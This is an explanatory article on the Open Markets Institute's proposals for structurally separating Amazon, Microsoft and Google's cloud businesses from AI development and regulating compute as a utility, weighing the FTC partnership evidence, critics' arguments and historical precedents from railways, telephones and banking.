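# Open Markets Institute proposals for structural separation and utility regulation of AI infrastructure

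## What problem in AI infrastructure does the Open Markets Institute want to solve?

The Open Markets Institute is a non-profit in Washington and Brussels that studies monopoly and campaigns against it. Since 2023 it has argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can steer artificial intelligence because they own the data centres that other AI companies need. It wants governments to separate those data centres from the three companies' other businesses, regulate them as a public utility, and pay for some computing capacity themselves.

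Barry Lynn founded the Institute and co-wrote its first report on AI. Max von Thun, who directs its European work, has contributed to most of the later ones. Courtney Radsch runs its centre for media and digital governance, and George Colville, a fellow in EU technology policy, has written much of its recent work on the cloud.

### From chips to applications

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer regulator, divided AI products into four layers in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The bottom layer is specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The second layer is the cloud. Cloud providers fill data centres with chips, connect and cool them, and rent out storage and processing power, which the trade calls compute. AI developers need compute for training,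 when a model learns from data, and for inference, when the finished model answers requests. The third layer is foundation models, which are large models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude that can serve many uses. The top layer is the applications that run on these models, such as chatbots and coding tools.

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Each belongs to a company that also designs AI chips, builds its own models and sells applications. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns several stages of a supply chain. Each hyperscaler also rents models to business customers through a catalogue that includes outside developers' models. Amazon, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models, owns shares in the company and competes with it.

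### How control of the cloud could become control of AI

The Institute's argument starts from market share. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have together taken about two thirds of business spending on cloud infrastructure since the third quarter of 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their combined share at 63% in the third quarter of 2025 (Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13%), up from 62% a year earlier and 61% the year before that. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a report for the trade publication CRN, puts it at 67% of a $143 billion market in the second quarter of 2026. That figure also comes from Synergy, but it may not count the same services, so it is weak evidence of a rise.

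The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a mid-2025 submission to the European Commission on a planned EU law, gives the Institute's fullest explanation of how the three companies kept their share of a fast-growing market. It argues that data centres cost more than almost any newcomer can pay, while the three companies could cover early losses from their other businesses. It says they then made it hard for customers to leave through egress fees (charges for moving data out), bundles of cloud services with other software, restrictive licences and technical formats that work on only one cloud. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025, found that under 1% of customers switch provider each year.

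The low switching rate could reflect either weak competition or satisfied customers. The Institute cites profit margins of 20 to 40% as proof that competition is weak. High margins combined with low switching make satisfaction a less likely explanation, but both figures cover cloud customers in general, and an AI company choosing where to train a model has little in common with a hospital moving its records.

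Cost is the more pressing problem for AI companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024, according to *The real winners of the AI Race* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies. No start-up can match that spending, so start-ups rent infrastructure instead. Von Thun and Hanley (2024) concluded in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* that an independent developer of large models can hardly survive without either a very large reserve of capital or a special deal with a cloud provider, and that the same company often supplies both.

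The companies that rent out computing power also sell their own AI models. In its submission, the Open Markets Institute states without qualification that these companies give their own models and those of their partners priority access to that computing power. This would be self-preferencing, in which a company gives its own products better terms than it gives rivals that depend on it. The institute adds that a cloud provider can see what its customers are building and which products sell, and can use that knowledge to compete with them.

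Finally, the Institute argues that companies that own vast data centres gain when AI needs them, and so have reason to steer the technology towards very large models, even where small, cheap ones would do the job better. This argument rests on incentives, and the Institute does little to rule out the simpler explanation that developers build large models because they work. One cloud provider gave that explanation in a document the FTC obtained, saying that the quality of results depended mostly on how much computing power went into training.

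The Institute also worries about outages and political pressure. It cites a Google Cloud failure in June 2025 that disrupted Spotify and the internet company Cloudflare, among others. Its other examples support its case less well. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which it cites repeatedly, began with a faulty security software update and would have happened regardless of who owned the clouds. It also cites the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to his Microsoft email in May 2025 after US sanctions. Microsoft denies cutting off services to the court itself, and email is an application rather than infrastructure.

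### What the FTC found inside the partnerships

The best test of this account is the FTC study, because its authors read contracts and internal papers that outsiders had never seen. In January 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about three partnerships, and the companies sent material until September of that year. The staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law. They did set out, from public reports, how much money had gone each way by January 2025:

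| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of each investment thus came back to the provider as rent. FTC staff called this circular spending. One provider noted internally that it took little risk, because if the developer ran out of money, it could rent the same machines to others or use them itself.

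The contracts covered more than money. At least one effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. One provider received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. Another document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the provider's own model became competitive, and a respondent warned that cloud companies might clone their partners' research. Switching cloud providers was also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

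This evidence supports the Institute's claims that the developers depended on companies that competed with them and that those companies learned a great deal from the relationship. The study offers much less evidence for the most serious charge, that cloud providers hold back compute from their partners' rivals. Staff listed this as something a provider "might consider". They found that in 2023 one provider could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, and they quoted another internal complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips. Both findings are consistent with self-preferencing, but equally consistent with an ordinary shortage in which the biggest buyers with the longest contracts are served first.

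The ownership ties have since grown. By winter 2026 all three hyperscalers were significant investors in Anthropic, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, and Microsoft remained one of the largest investors in OpenAI. Microsoft put its OpenAI stake at roughly 27% in October 2025. The hyperscalers have also made many smaller investments in start-ups, which Tech Policy Press' *Big Cloud is Building Power Via Pervasive Investments* treats as a less visible form of the same dependence.

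### How the proposals developed, 2023 to 2026

The Open Markets Institute set out the core of its programme from the start. *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) called for governments to recognise cloud computing as essential infrastructure, take it out of the hands of the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. This was one of many demands in the report, which dealt as much with misinformation, the decline of news, copyright and surveillance advertising. Its main contribution was to join the previously separate debates about AI and monopoly.

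Von Thun wrote the 2024 report with Daniel Hanley, with support from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It narrowed the subject to competition and traced concentration to five sources: computing power, data, capital, technical expertise and the wider "ecosystems" of products that the large companies control. Von Thun and Hanley also gave the partnerships a prominent place in their argument and matched each threat to legal tools, many of which already existed in law. A shorter brief by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, *AI and Market Concentration*, condensed the two reports for governments in the US, the EU and the UK.

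The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a May 2025 report by von Thun and Claire Lavin, was devoted to the cloud. It treated the cloud as a single system on which hospitals, banks and armies depend, with AI as one user among many. It also proposed the three remedies together for the first time: utility regulation, the sale of the cloud businesses by their parent companies, and public money for computing. The submission to the European Commission a few weeks later added that nobody could say how much more cloud capacity Europe needed, because nobody knew how much it had or how much of that was in use.

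*Taming the Hyperscalers*, published in February 2026, applied the programme to Europe. Von Thun and Colville relied on existing EU laws, above all the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for dominant platforms. The 2025 report had proposed that the three companies sell their clouds, but the new brief proposed that Europe move towards "full ownership (or functional) separation". Functional separation would let a company keep its cloud if it ran it at arm's length. In September 2026, Colville published a brief on the cloud and the Digital Markets Act, which the Open Markets Institute summarises on its *Reports & White Papers* page as a case for urgent changes to that law.

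### Is the market closing or opening up?

Other economists look at the same companies and see a healthy market. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) wrote *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and the companies they regulate. Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators were among the project's supporters, and the centre says that none of them is responsible for the contents.

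They argue that competition in a young industry should be judged by whether newcomers can raise money and bring out better products, not by market shares, and that newcomers in AI plainly can do both. Many developers now start from an open model, which anyone can download, and adapt it at a fraction of the cost of building their own. As work shifts from training to adaptation and inference, smaller cloud providers without enormous data centres should be able to win more of it. They conclude that the hyperscalers have so far helped competition in AI on balance, by providing small developers with money and machines, and that there is limited evidence that the hyperscalers have unduly constrained what those developers do.

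Meyers and Bourreau concede, however, that the hyperscalers seem to win an even larger share of business from AI developers than from other customers, which they call a potential concern, and that lock-in could still become serious. Their point about falling barriers also holds only for firms that adapt open models, which takes less compute each year. Building the most capable model takes far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected that to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The two sides are partly talking about different markets, and the Institute's argument is much stronger for the market in the most capable models.

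CoreWeave, a new cloud company that specialises in AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years and became one of the world's ten largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That is a little over 1% of the market, and the hyperscalers' combined share did not fall during those two years. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* suggests that challengers may struggle to grow further because CoreWeave and Oracle can supply machines but lack the hyperscalers' advantages in data, talent and routes to customers.

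Market shares have shifted more among the leaders. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower, according to Synergy figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time, so one of the hyperscalers' largest customers is now also a leading supplier. Over the same year, the market grew from $107 billion to $168 billion a quarter. That growth is hard to reconcile with the doubts the Institute expressed in 2025 about whether demand for AI computing would last.

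The largest developers also buy computing from more than one provider. Anthropic was already buying from both Amazon and Google when the FTC studied it. Microsoft, once OpenAI's exclusive provider, gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts in October 2025, which left OpenAI freer to buy from others. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

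Anthropic added Azure in November 2025 and committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity. Contracts like this may be a sign of dependence. The FTC staff warned that spending commitments can narrow a developer's options and turn it into a long-term customer. They also thought developers might accept longer commitments than they otherwise would because the investment and the computing capacity come together.

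Yet no cloud provider wants to lose a customer with tens of billions of dollars to spend. Even in 2024, the FTC found that developers' discounts were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones, and that one provider valued its partnership partly because it kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. The provider that expected to rent its machines to someone else if its partner failed was also dealing with only a few billion dollars. Finding another tenant for data centres at today's scale would be much harder, which gives the developer some leverage.

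Which side has more bargaining power depends on whether the developer must pay for capacity it does not use and how easily it could move its work, as well as on the size of the contract. If these conditions favour the developers, the Institute would have to give up its view that even the leading ones are captives, but its concern for everyone else would still hold. A start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month has no such bargaining power, and every long contract that a giant customer signs leaves less capacity for it to rent.

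## How would cloud and chip businesses be separated from AI development?

In its May 2025 report, the Open Markets Institute mainly demands that Amazon, Microsoft and Google divest their cloud businesses, which would then operate as independent companies. This is structural separation, a rule that bars a company from owning both an essential input and a business that competes with the input's customers. A parent company can comply by selling the business or by spinning it off as a new company and giving the new company's shares to its own shareholders.

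The wording of the demand has varied. A few weeks after the report, the Open Markets Institute told the European Commission that the companies should divest "the bulk of their cloud operations", without saying what they could keep. In a Financial Times article, *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, von Thun called separation the most ambitious of his proposals and asked governments only to consider it. In February 2026, von Thun and Colville were willing to accept functional separation in Europe as an alternative.

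Ownership separation would require Google to give up Google Cloud, while functional separation would let Google keep the business and its profits as long as Google Cloud treated Google's AI teams like any other customer.

### Why conduct rules might not be enough

The Institute wants divestiture to stop companies from favouring their own products and from using those products to hold on to cloud customers. Microsoft, for example, charges more for its software when customers run it on a rival's cloud. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, cites a report that Amazon would let WarnerMedia launch HBO Max on Fire TV only if WarnerMedia extended its cloud contract. After divestiture, the cloud company would no longer have a sister company whose models it could favour, and its former parent would no longer have a cloud service to promote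 through its other products.

The Institute wants governments to ban both practices, but it argues that the three companies have strong incentives to disadvantage customers with whom they compete. A ban that left ownership unchanged would not remove those incentives. Each company would still gain when a rival's model failed, so it would have reason to look for ways to harm rivals that the ban does not cover.

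The Institute relies on a legal argument that Lina Khan, who had worked there and later chaired the FTC, made in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Khan points to two mergers that US authorities approved with conditions on the companies' conduct, Comcast's with NBC and Live Nation's with Ticketmaster. Comcast broke its conditions, and the Justice Department later investigated whether Live Nation was using its concert venues to force its ticketing service on customers. Khan argues that an ownership ban is easier to enforce than such conditions because officials need not monitor a company's daily decisions. The FTC's study of AI partnerships supports her argument, since even internal documents did not settle whether cloud providers had favoured their partners.

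Divestiture alone would not have all the effects the Institute expects. In its submission to the Commission, the Institute says that separation would reduce market concentration and resolve geopolitical concerns. But spinning off the three clouds would leave their market shares unchanged, and an independent Amazon Web Services would still be an American company under American law. To change that, governments would have to break up the clouds themselves or transfer their European operations to European owners.

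### Where the cut could fall

Taking the cloud away from its parent is only one option. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists others, including a ban on cloud companies making foundation models and a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. Governments could also separate chip design from the cloud. The Open Markets Institute has gone further on some of these than on others:

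| Separation | What it would prevent | The Institute's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud from parent company | Microsoft owning both Azure and Windows | Demands it |
| Cloud from AI models | An independent Azure building models that compete with its customers' | Implies it |
| Chip design from cloud | Google both designing AI chips and renting them out | Criticises joint ownership but does not ask for a split |
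| Cloud companies from shares in AI developers | Amazon owning part of Anthropic | Wants case-by-case review, not a ban |

A divested cloud business could immediately start building its own models, which would recreate the conflict of interest. The Institute's reasoning therefore implies that it should be permanently banned from doing so, although the recommendations do not explicitly include a ban. On investments, the Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) asked US authorities to examine partnerships under existing merger law and block them if necessary.

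Chips are the least settled part of the programme. *Google's Proprietary AI Chips and a Playbook for Stopping Private Equity* (FitzGerald 2026), an issue of the Institute's newsletter, examined the chips that the hyperscalers design for themselves: Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. These could free AI companies from relying on Nvidia, which charges up to $40,000 for a chip that costs an estimated $6,400 to make. FitzGerald objects that customers could rent TPUs from Google Cloud but not buy them. Developers must tailor their software to the chip it runs on, so a company that has built its models around TPUs would need a costly rewrite to leave Google.

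FitzGerald suggests extending the EU's Data Act, which is meant to make switching clouds easier, to cover chips. FitzGerald adds that this would not solve the problem while chip design and cloud services remain "under the same roof", but does not call for a split. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, published the same month as FitzGerald's article, does not include a split among its main recommendations either.

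Spinning off Google Cloud might not end this lock-in. If the TPU designs went with the cloud business, customers would depend on Google Cloud as much as before. If Google kept the designs, it would have more reason to sell chips to every cloud, since it would no longer have its own cloud to protect, but it might still save the best chips for its own models. An independent chip company would have the clearest interest in selling to everyone.

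### What would happen to Google?

Ramzanali has drafted a law, which the Institute has not done. The draft divides cloud computing into three parts that the industry already recognises. Infrastructure as a service means raw processing power, storage and networks. Platform as a service adds tools for customers to build and run their own programs. Software as a service means finished programs, such as Microsoft's online version of Office. A company that sells infrastructure or platforms could not own a business that makes, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software, but it could still use AI to improve its own operations. Companies would have 12 months to comply, and the separated businesses could not share directors or staff.

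Applied to Google, the proposals would work out roughly as follows:

| Google's assets | Institute's EU submission (2025) | Ramzanali's draft law | Functional separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres that serve cloud customers | Most go to a new company | Go to a new company | Google keeps them in a separate unit |
| Data centres that serve only Google | Not stated | Google can keep them | Google keeps them |
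| TPU designs | Not stated | Either company can own them | Google keeps them |
| Gemini, Google's main AI model | Google keeps it | Google keeps it | Google keeps it, but buys computing at arm's length |
| Shares in Anthropic | Not stated | Google can keep them if it leaves the cloud business | Google keeps them |
| Could the cloud business sell its own models? | Not stated | No | The cloud unit could not, but Google could |

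Ramzanali acknowledges a large gap in the draft law, which exempts data centres that a company uses only for itself, as Meta does. Google could therefore keep enough machines to train and run Gemini, and would still own everything from the chip to the chatbot. It would lose its power over the AI companies that rent from Google Cloud, but would keep the advantage of owning data centres that those companies cannot afford. If Google kept the newest chips, the independent cloud business would also have less to rent out.

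It is harder to tell which shareholdings in AI developers the draft would allow. It would bar a cloud company from holding a "beneficial interest" in an AI business, meaning access to its sensitive information or a say in its strategy. It would also treat owning 25% of the shares as control. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is above that threshold and Google's 14% stake in Anthropic is below it. A cloud company with a stake like Google's could therefore keep it only by giving up any access to sensitive information and any influence over strategy. The weekly revenue reports that the FTC found in one partnership would probably violate the ban on beneficial interests.

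Some of the draft's wording is broader than its purpose requires. A ban on owning any business that "utilizes" AI would cover Amazon's online shop. A ban on making models available would seem to cover the catalogues through which cloud companies rent out other developers' models, so AWS might have to stop selling Anthropic's. The draft also sets no minimum size, so if any of Anthropic's own cloud services count as infrastructure or a platform, Anthropic too would have to choose between those services and its models. Congress could fix these problems with narrower definitions.

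### Railways, telephones, banks and mainframes

Khan and Ramzanali both cite the American railways. By 1900, six firms owned 90% of the country's anthracite, a hard coal, and a handful of railways controlled the market. Independent mine operators complained that the railways would not give them enough wagons. In 1906 Congress passed the commodities clause, which forbade railways to carry goods they had produced or had an interest in, except timber.

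The railways fought the clause in court for more than a decade. The Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that a railway could carry coal from a company in which it held shares, as long as that company was genuinely separate. In 1915 the Court rejected an arrangement in which the coal company shared the railway's office building and had the railway's vice president as its president. In another case in 1920, it demanded "entire independence". Even so, railways continued to dominate coal, which some historians blame partly on bankers such as J.P. Morgan who controlled both industries.

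This history gives reason to doubt functional separation, because a business that keeps its owner can easily keep favouring that owner. Ownership separation can also be evaded through contracts. Khan notes that the Court recognised railways could use exclusive contracts to get what the law would not let them own. An independent Google Cloud could likewise sign a 20-year contract giving Gemini priority on its machines. The railway comparison is imperfect, because engineers design chips, data centres and models to work together, whereas coal does not have to suit the track that carries it. A large AI developer can also choose between several clouds.

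AT&T offers a more encouraging example. It owned most of America's local telephone lines, along with a long-distance network and the factories that made its equipment. In 1984, under a settlement with the Justice Department, it handed the local lines to seven regional companies. Rival long-distance companies could then reach customers through local companies that had no long-distance business to protect. The Benton Institute's *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup* describes the result as a win for consumers and competitors, and credits regulators and antitrust enforcers together. But most of those local lines were monopolies that a specialist regulator had overseen for decades, and cloud computing has no such regulator.

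Functional separation also has a precedent in telephone regulation. In 1971, the US communications regulator allowed telephone companies to sell data processing only through subsidiaries with their own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, which it called "maximum separation". Services that both carried and processed data soon made the boundary between the two activities unclear, and within a decade the regulator had to draw a new one. Cloud companies sell hundreds of products that could raise the same difficulty.

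Banking shows that a separation can last if lawmakers keep closing loopholes. A 1956 law gave companies that controlled two or more banks two years to sell most of their other businesses. The six largest banks then formed holding companies with only one bank each, which the law did not cover until Congress changed it in 1970. When Walmart tried to acquire a bank in the 2000s, critics feared it would press the bank to overlook credit problems, and Walmart withdrew. Cloud computing has a similar conflict of interest, but governments have an additional reason to separate banks, because the state insures their deposits. Khan and Ramzanali use banking as a precedent for separation, while the Institute mentions finance mainly as a model of an industry that governments should oversee as a single system.

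Open Markets Institute's *The Lessons from IBM's Long-Lived Monopoly* (2026) calls IBM's decades-long hold on mainframes, the large computers that many banks and governments use, a "cautionary tale" for cloud and AI. IBM had faced a form of functional separation under a 1956 settlement, which made it sell data-processing services through a subsidiary and treat that subsidiary like any outside customer. IBM's dominance in mainframes lasted much longer, but this is a poor test of separation because separating the subsidiary did nothing to help customers run their software on rival machines. The closest parallel today is with the TPU, Google's AI chip, and it suggests that breaking up ownership without making chips and software more compatible may achieve little.

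### Would separation make the cloud worse?

*The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, a post on the software engineering blog High Scalability, argues that there is no sensible place to split a cloud platform because every part of it is a service built on another service. Its main example is Nitro, hardware and software that Amazon designed to make its servers faster and more secure. The post claims that Amazon would not have built Nitro unless it could use it across all its services, and that outages would last longer if different companies ran different layers and blamed each other.

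These points are strongest against splitting up the cloud business itself, such as by separating raw computing power from databases. Ramzanali accepts that governments cannot yet separate infrastructure from platforms, so his proposal keeps them together. It would therefore not split Nitro.

Separating AI models from the chips that run them is harder, since Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. Separation could slow that work, but companies with different owners can still design chips and models together. Microsoft developed its first Maia chip in partnership with OpenAI, a separate company in which it holds a minority stake. Negotiating a contract takes longer than giving an instruction within one company, and neither side of the debate has measured the effect of that delay.

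The blog also predicts that cloud companies would invest less, raise prices and let their services decline, as it says regulated telephone companies did. Amazon's cloud business seems unlikely to run short of money, since it brought in about 60% of the company's operating profit in the year to March 2025. Separation might hurt Google Cloud and Azure more, because a new data centre is less risky to build when a parent company promises to use part of it.

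Ramzanali replies that shareholders could gain from a separation, because they would exchange one asset for another and some customers dislike buying computing from a competitor. But if the gain were clear, at least one of the companies would probably have tried separating its businesses. Their managers may prefer to run larger companies, but they may also know that the businesses are worth more together.

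Technological change could also make the rule obsolete. In 1970 the US communications regulator barred the three big television networks from syndicating their own programmes and from taking a financial interest in those of independent producers. Hollywood studios benefited from the rules and lobbied to keep them. The regulator abolished them only in 1995, after cable and video recorders had weakened the networks. A rule separating cloud from AI would need regular review, which would reduce the simplicity that Khan sees as its main advantage.

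### What the Google cases mean for a break-up

In two recent cases, American federal judges found that Google, one of the three companies, held illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology, but neither ordered a break-up. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in September 2026 that a forced sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that she instead ordered changes to limit Google's ability to favour its own services. The Institute considers this kind of remedy inadequate on its own.

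Barry Lynn called the decisions "cowardice" in an October 2026 interview with Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* He considered the findings against Google a huge victory and said years of litigation had kept the company from making disruptive takeovers. But he thought the judges had lost their nerve when deciding what to do with "the biggest corporation in human history".

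Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, put more of the blame on the government's lawyers in the same interview. He said that Google had described its systems as nearly impossible to separate, and that the government had not brought in enough engineers to show otherwise. He added that Google advertises how well its AI rewrites code, so it should not need so long to separate its own. Lynn agreed that the Justice Department had failed to explain how easy a break-up could be. Kshirsagar's criticism also applies to the Institute, because its proposals leave out the details a court would want if asked to split Google Cloud from Google.

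Opponents of break-ups welcomed the ruling. Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) argued that punishing a company for building the best product does not help users. This is a weak defence of a company that two courts have found broke the law. It is a stronger argument in cloud computing, where no American court has made such a finding against any of the three.

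The Institute's March 2025 submission said enforcers should seek divestiture of conflicted businesses "such as cloud" after proving monopolistic conduct in court. That route now looks difficult. US authorities have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, although cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial. Congress could order a separation without proof that anyone had broken the law, as it did with railways in 1906 and banks in 1956. Members of both parties have proposed such bills for digital platforms, but Ramzanali told The American Prospect that the bills had not gained enough momentum to pass.

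## What would it mean to regulate computing power as a utility?

Governments could regulate the three clouds as utilities with or without a break-up, and they would not have to win a monopoly case first. The Open Markets Institute wants both utility regulation and break-ups. *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls utility regulation an essential complement to break-ups because governments have used it to enforce duties such as equal treatment. Without such duties, an Azure separated from Microsoft could still refuse one customer or give another a secret discount.

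The proposal draws on two overlapping bodies of law, one of which is common carrier law. A common carrier is a business that must serve the public without unreasonable discrimination. Ramzanali divides this obligation into a duty to serve all comers and a duty to treat them equally. A ferry company that carried everyone but charged its owner's friends half price would meet the duty to serve but break the duty of equal treatment.

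Public utility law controls more of how a company operates. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) describes utilities as essentially legal monopolies that governments oversee to keep service reliable and prices fair. (Michelle Nie previously worked with the Institute.) An electricity company usually has both sets of duties, since it must connect every household in its area and a regulator approves its rates. A courier might have to accept every parcel but still be able to set its own prices.

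The Institute's proposal is closest to common carriage, with added supervision of safety and costs. The Institute told the European Commission that treating the cloud as a utility "does not mean public ownership", and it wants more cloud providers, which is incompatible with a legal monopoly.

### The rules the Institute wants

In its May 2025 report, the Open Markets Institute called for a dedicated cloud regulator. Von Thun and Colville proposed a central EU body to oversee the dominant providers.

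Customers would get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The Open Markets Institute explained in its submission on the Cloud and AI Development Act that providers could not "arbitrarily" restrict, degrade or cut off a customer's access, or give privileged access to chosen customers or their own services. Much would depend on what counts as arbitrary. Nie and colleagues cite Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon said Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. Under the Institute's rule, a regulator would make the final decision on whether that reason was good enough.

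Providers would also have to publish their prices, show that these were "proportionate to actual costs" and offer them to everyone, without tailoring discounts or credits to individual customers. Credits are free cloud services that providers give to start-ups, among others. Ramzanali cites a finding by France's competition authority that credits reach customers just as they are making long-term technical choices. Banning tailored credits would remove one way of locking customers in, but some young companies would lose a subsidy unless providers offered the same credits to all of them.

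The Institute asks for more than equal treatment, though it does not ask for a price cap. A regulator that can reject a price as out of proportion to costs is limiting prices in practice. It would also have to decide what the costs are, which depends partly on how long a chip is assumed to last. The purchase price of a $40,000 chip that runs continuously works out at $1.14 an hour over four years, but 76 cents, a third less, over six. Electricity, buildings and a return for investors would add to that. The Institute objects to the industry's current margins but does not say in its submission what margin would be acceptable.

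Other rules would make it easier to leave a cloud provider or use several at once. Providers would have to adopt common data formats and open standards, such as Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The Institute would first make basic infrastructure from different providers work together, and later require that developers be able to offer the same software on several clouds. Ramzanali points out that large datasets take time to move whatever the rules say, and that customers must retrain staff and rewrite code. Common standards are more realistic for storage and raw processing power than for all 356 products that Amazon Web Services (AWS) alone lists.

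Finally, regular audits and stress tests would check how well providers could cope with failures. Just as bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a recession, a cloud regulator could test which hospitals would lose their records if a group of data centres failed. Providers would also have to report their emissions, resource use, the number and type of their chips, and how much of their capacity customers were using or had reserved each month.

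### What equal terms would change

A hypothetical example shows what the pricing rules could and could not do. A cloud provider rents 10,000 chips for a year to an independent AI developer at $3 per chip per hour, and another 10,000 identical chips to its own AI unit at $2. Over 8,760 hours, the developer pays $262.8 million and the AI unit pays $175.2 million, a difference of $87.6 million.

An equal-terms rule would forbid this, but the provider could comply by raising its own unit's price to $3. The parent company would lose nothing, because the cloud business would gain exactly what the AI unit lost. The developer would still pay $262.8 million. Equal treatment would lower the developer's bill only if something else, such as the Institute's cost test, also held down the common price. Separate ownership would also help, because an independent AI company could not recover the extra dollar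 through its parent.

Volume discounts complicate the rule. Suppose the provider publishes a price of $3 for orders of up to 50,000 chips and $2 for larger ones, and its own AI unit orders 60,000. The discount is open to everyone, but only very large customers can order enough chips to qualify. The Institute's ban on tailored discounts might not cover this, so the regulator would have to check whether large orders cost less to serve.

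Some discounts reflect lower costs. If chips rented by the hour sit idle a third of the time, the provider must charge $3 for each rented hour to earn as much as it would from a customer paying $2 around the clock. That would justify a lower price for a year's commitment, but not the original gap, because the developer and the AI unit both committed to a year.

Equal prices also do not settle who gets chips when there are too few. Suppose the provider has only 10,000 chips left and charges everyone $3. A start-up asks first, for 200 chips for a month. The independent developer then asks for 5,000 for a year, and the provider's own AI unit asks last, for 10,000 for three years. The provider could share them out in several ways:

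| Rule | Start-up | Independent developer | Provider's AI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 200 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Longest contract first | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Same percentage of every order | 132 | 3,289 | 6,579 |

Each rule applies equally to everyone, but the second leaves the provider's competitors with nothing. This makes the FTC's evidence on scarce chips ambiguous, although Ramzanali reads it as favouritism towards a large AI partner. A ban on "privileged access" would mean little until the regulator chose a rule for sharing out chips. The Institute's proposed capacity reports would help enforce that rule, since they could reveal chips sitting idle while competitors waited.

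### Railway rebates, telephones and electricity

The closest precedent for the pricing rules is the regulation of American railways. Nie and colleagues describe how Standard Oil received secret rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid full price. Railways also charged more per mile on short local routes than on long ones. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates, prohibited discriminatory practices and made railways disclose their prices. Today's cloud providers offer private discounts to customers who commit to spending large sums. Like the railway rebates, these discounts are secret and favour big customers.

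Nie and colleagues say regulation effectively ended the railways' secret deals, but only after decades. Published rates also could not solve the independent mines' shortage of wagons, and Congress had to expand the railway regulator's powers in 1906.

Publishing prices could also weaken competition in a market with three large sellers. A provider can use a secret discount to win a customer from a competitor. If all prices were public, competitors could match each cut immediately, so providers would have little reason to make one. This risk did not arise when a railway was the only line into a town, because it had no competitors there.

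Congress extended much of the railway law to telephones in the Communications Act of 1934. By the 1960s, according to Werbach's *The Network Utility* (2011), experts were discussing a "computer utility", and the US communications regulator began to consider how its rules should apply to computing.

That regulator later used the 1934 law to impose net neutrality, which barred broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from selling faster delivery. The ban on selling faster delivery is a useful model for scarce chips because it governs which customers are served first as well as what they pay. But the regulator repeatedly adopted and repealed the policy, and in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected its legal basis. A cloud regulator would have clearer legal authority if Congress wrote the duties into a new law.

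The Institute most often compares computing power to electricity, but the two differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Most homes have only one set of wires, while cloud customers can choose among providers. Electricity is also the same whoever generates it, whereas the usefulness of chips depends on how they are connected. A fast network linking 10,000 chips makes it possible to train a model that the same chips couldn't train if they were scattered.

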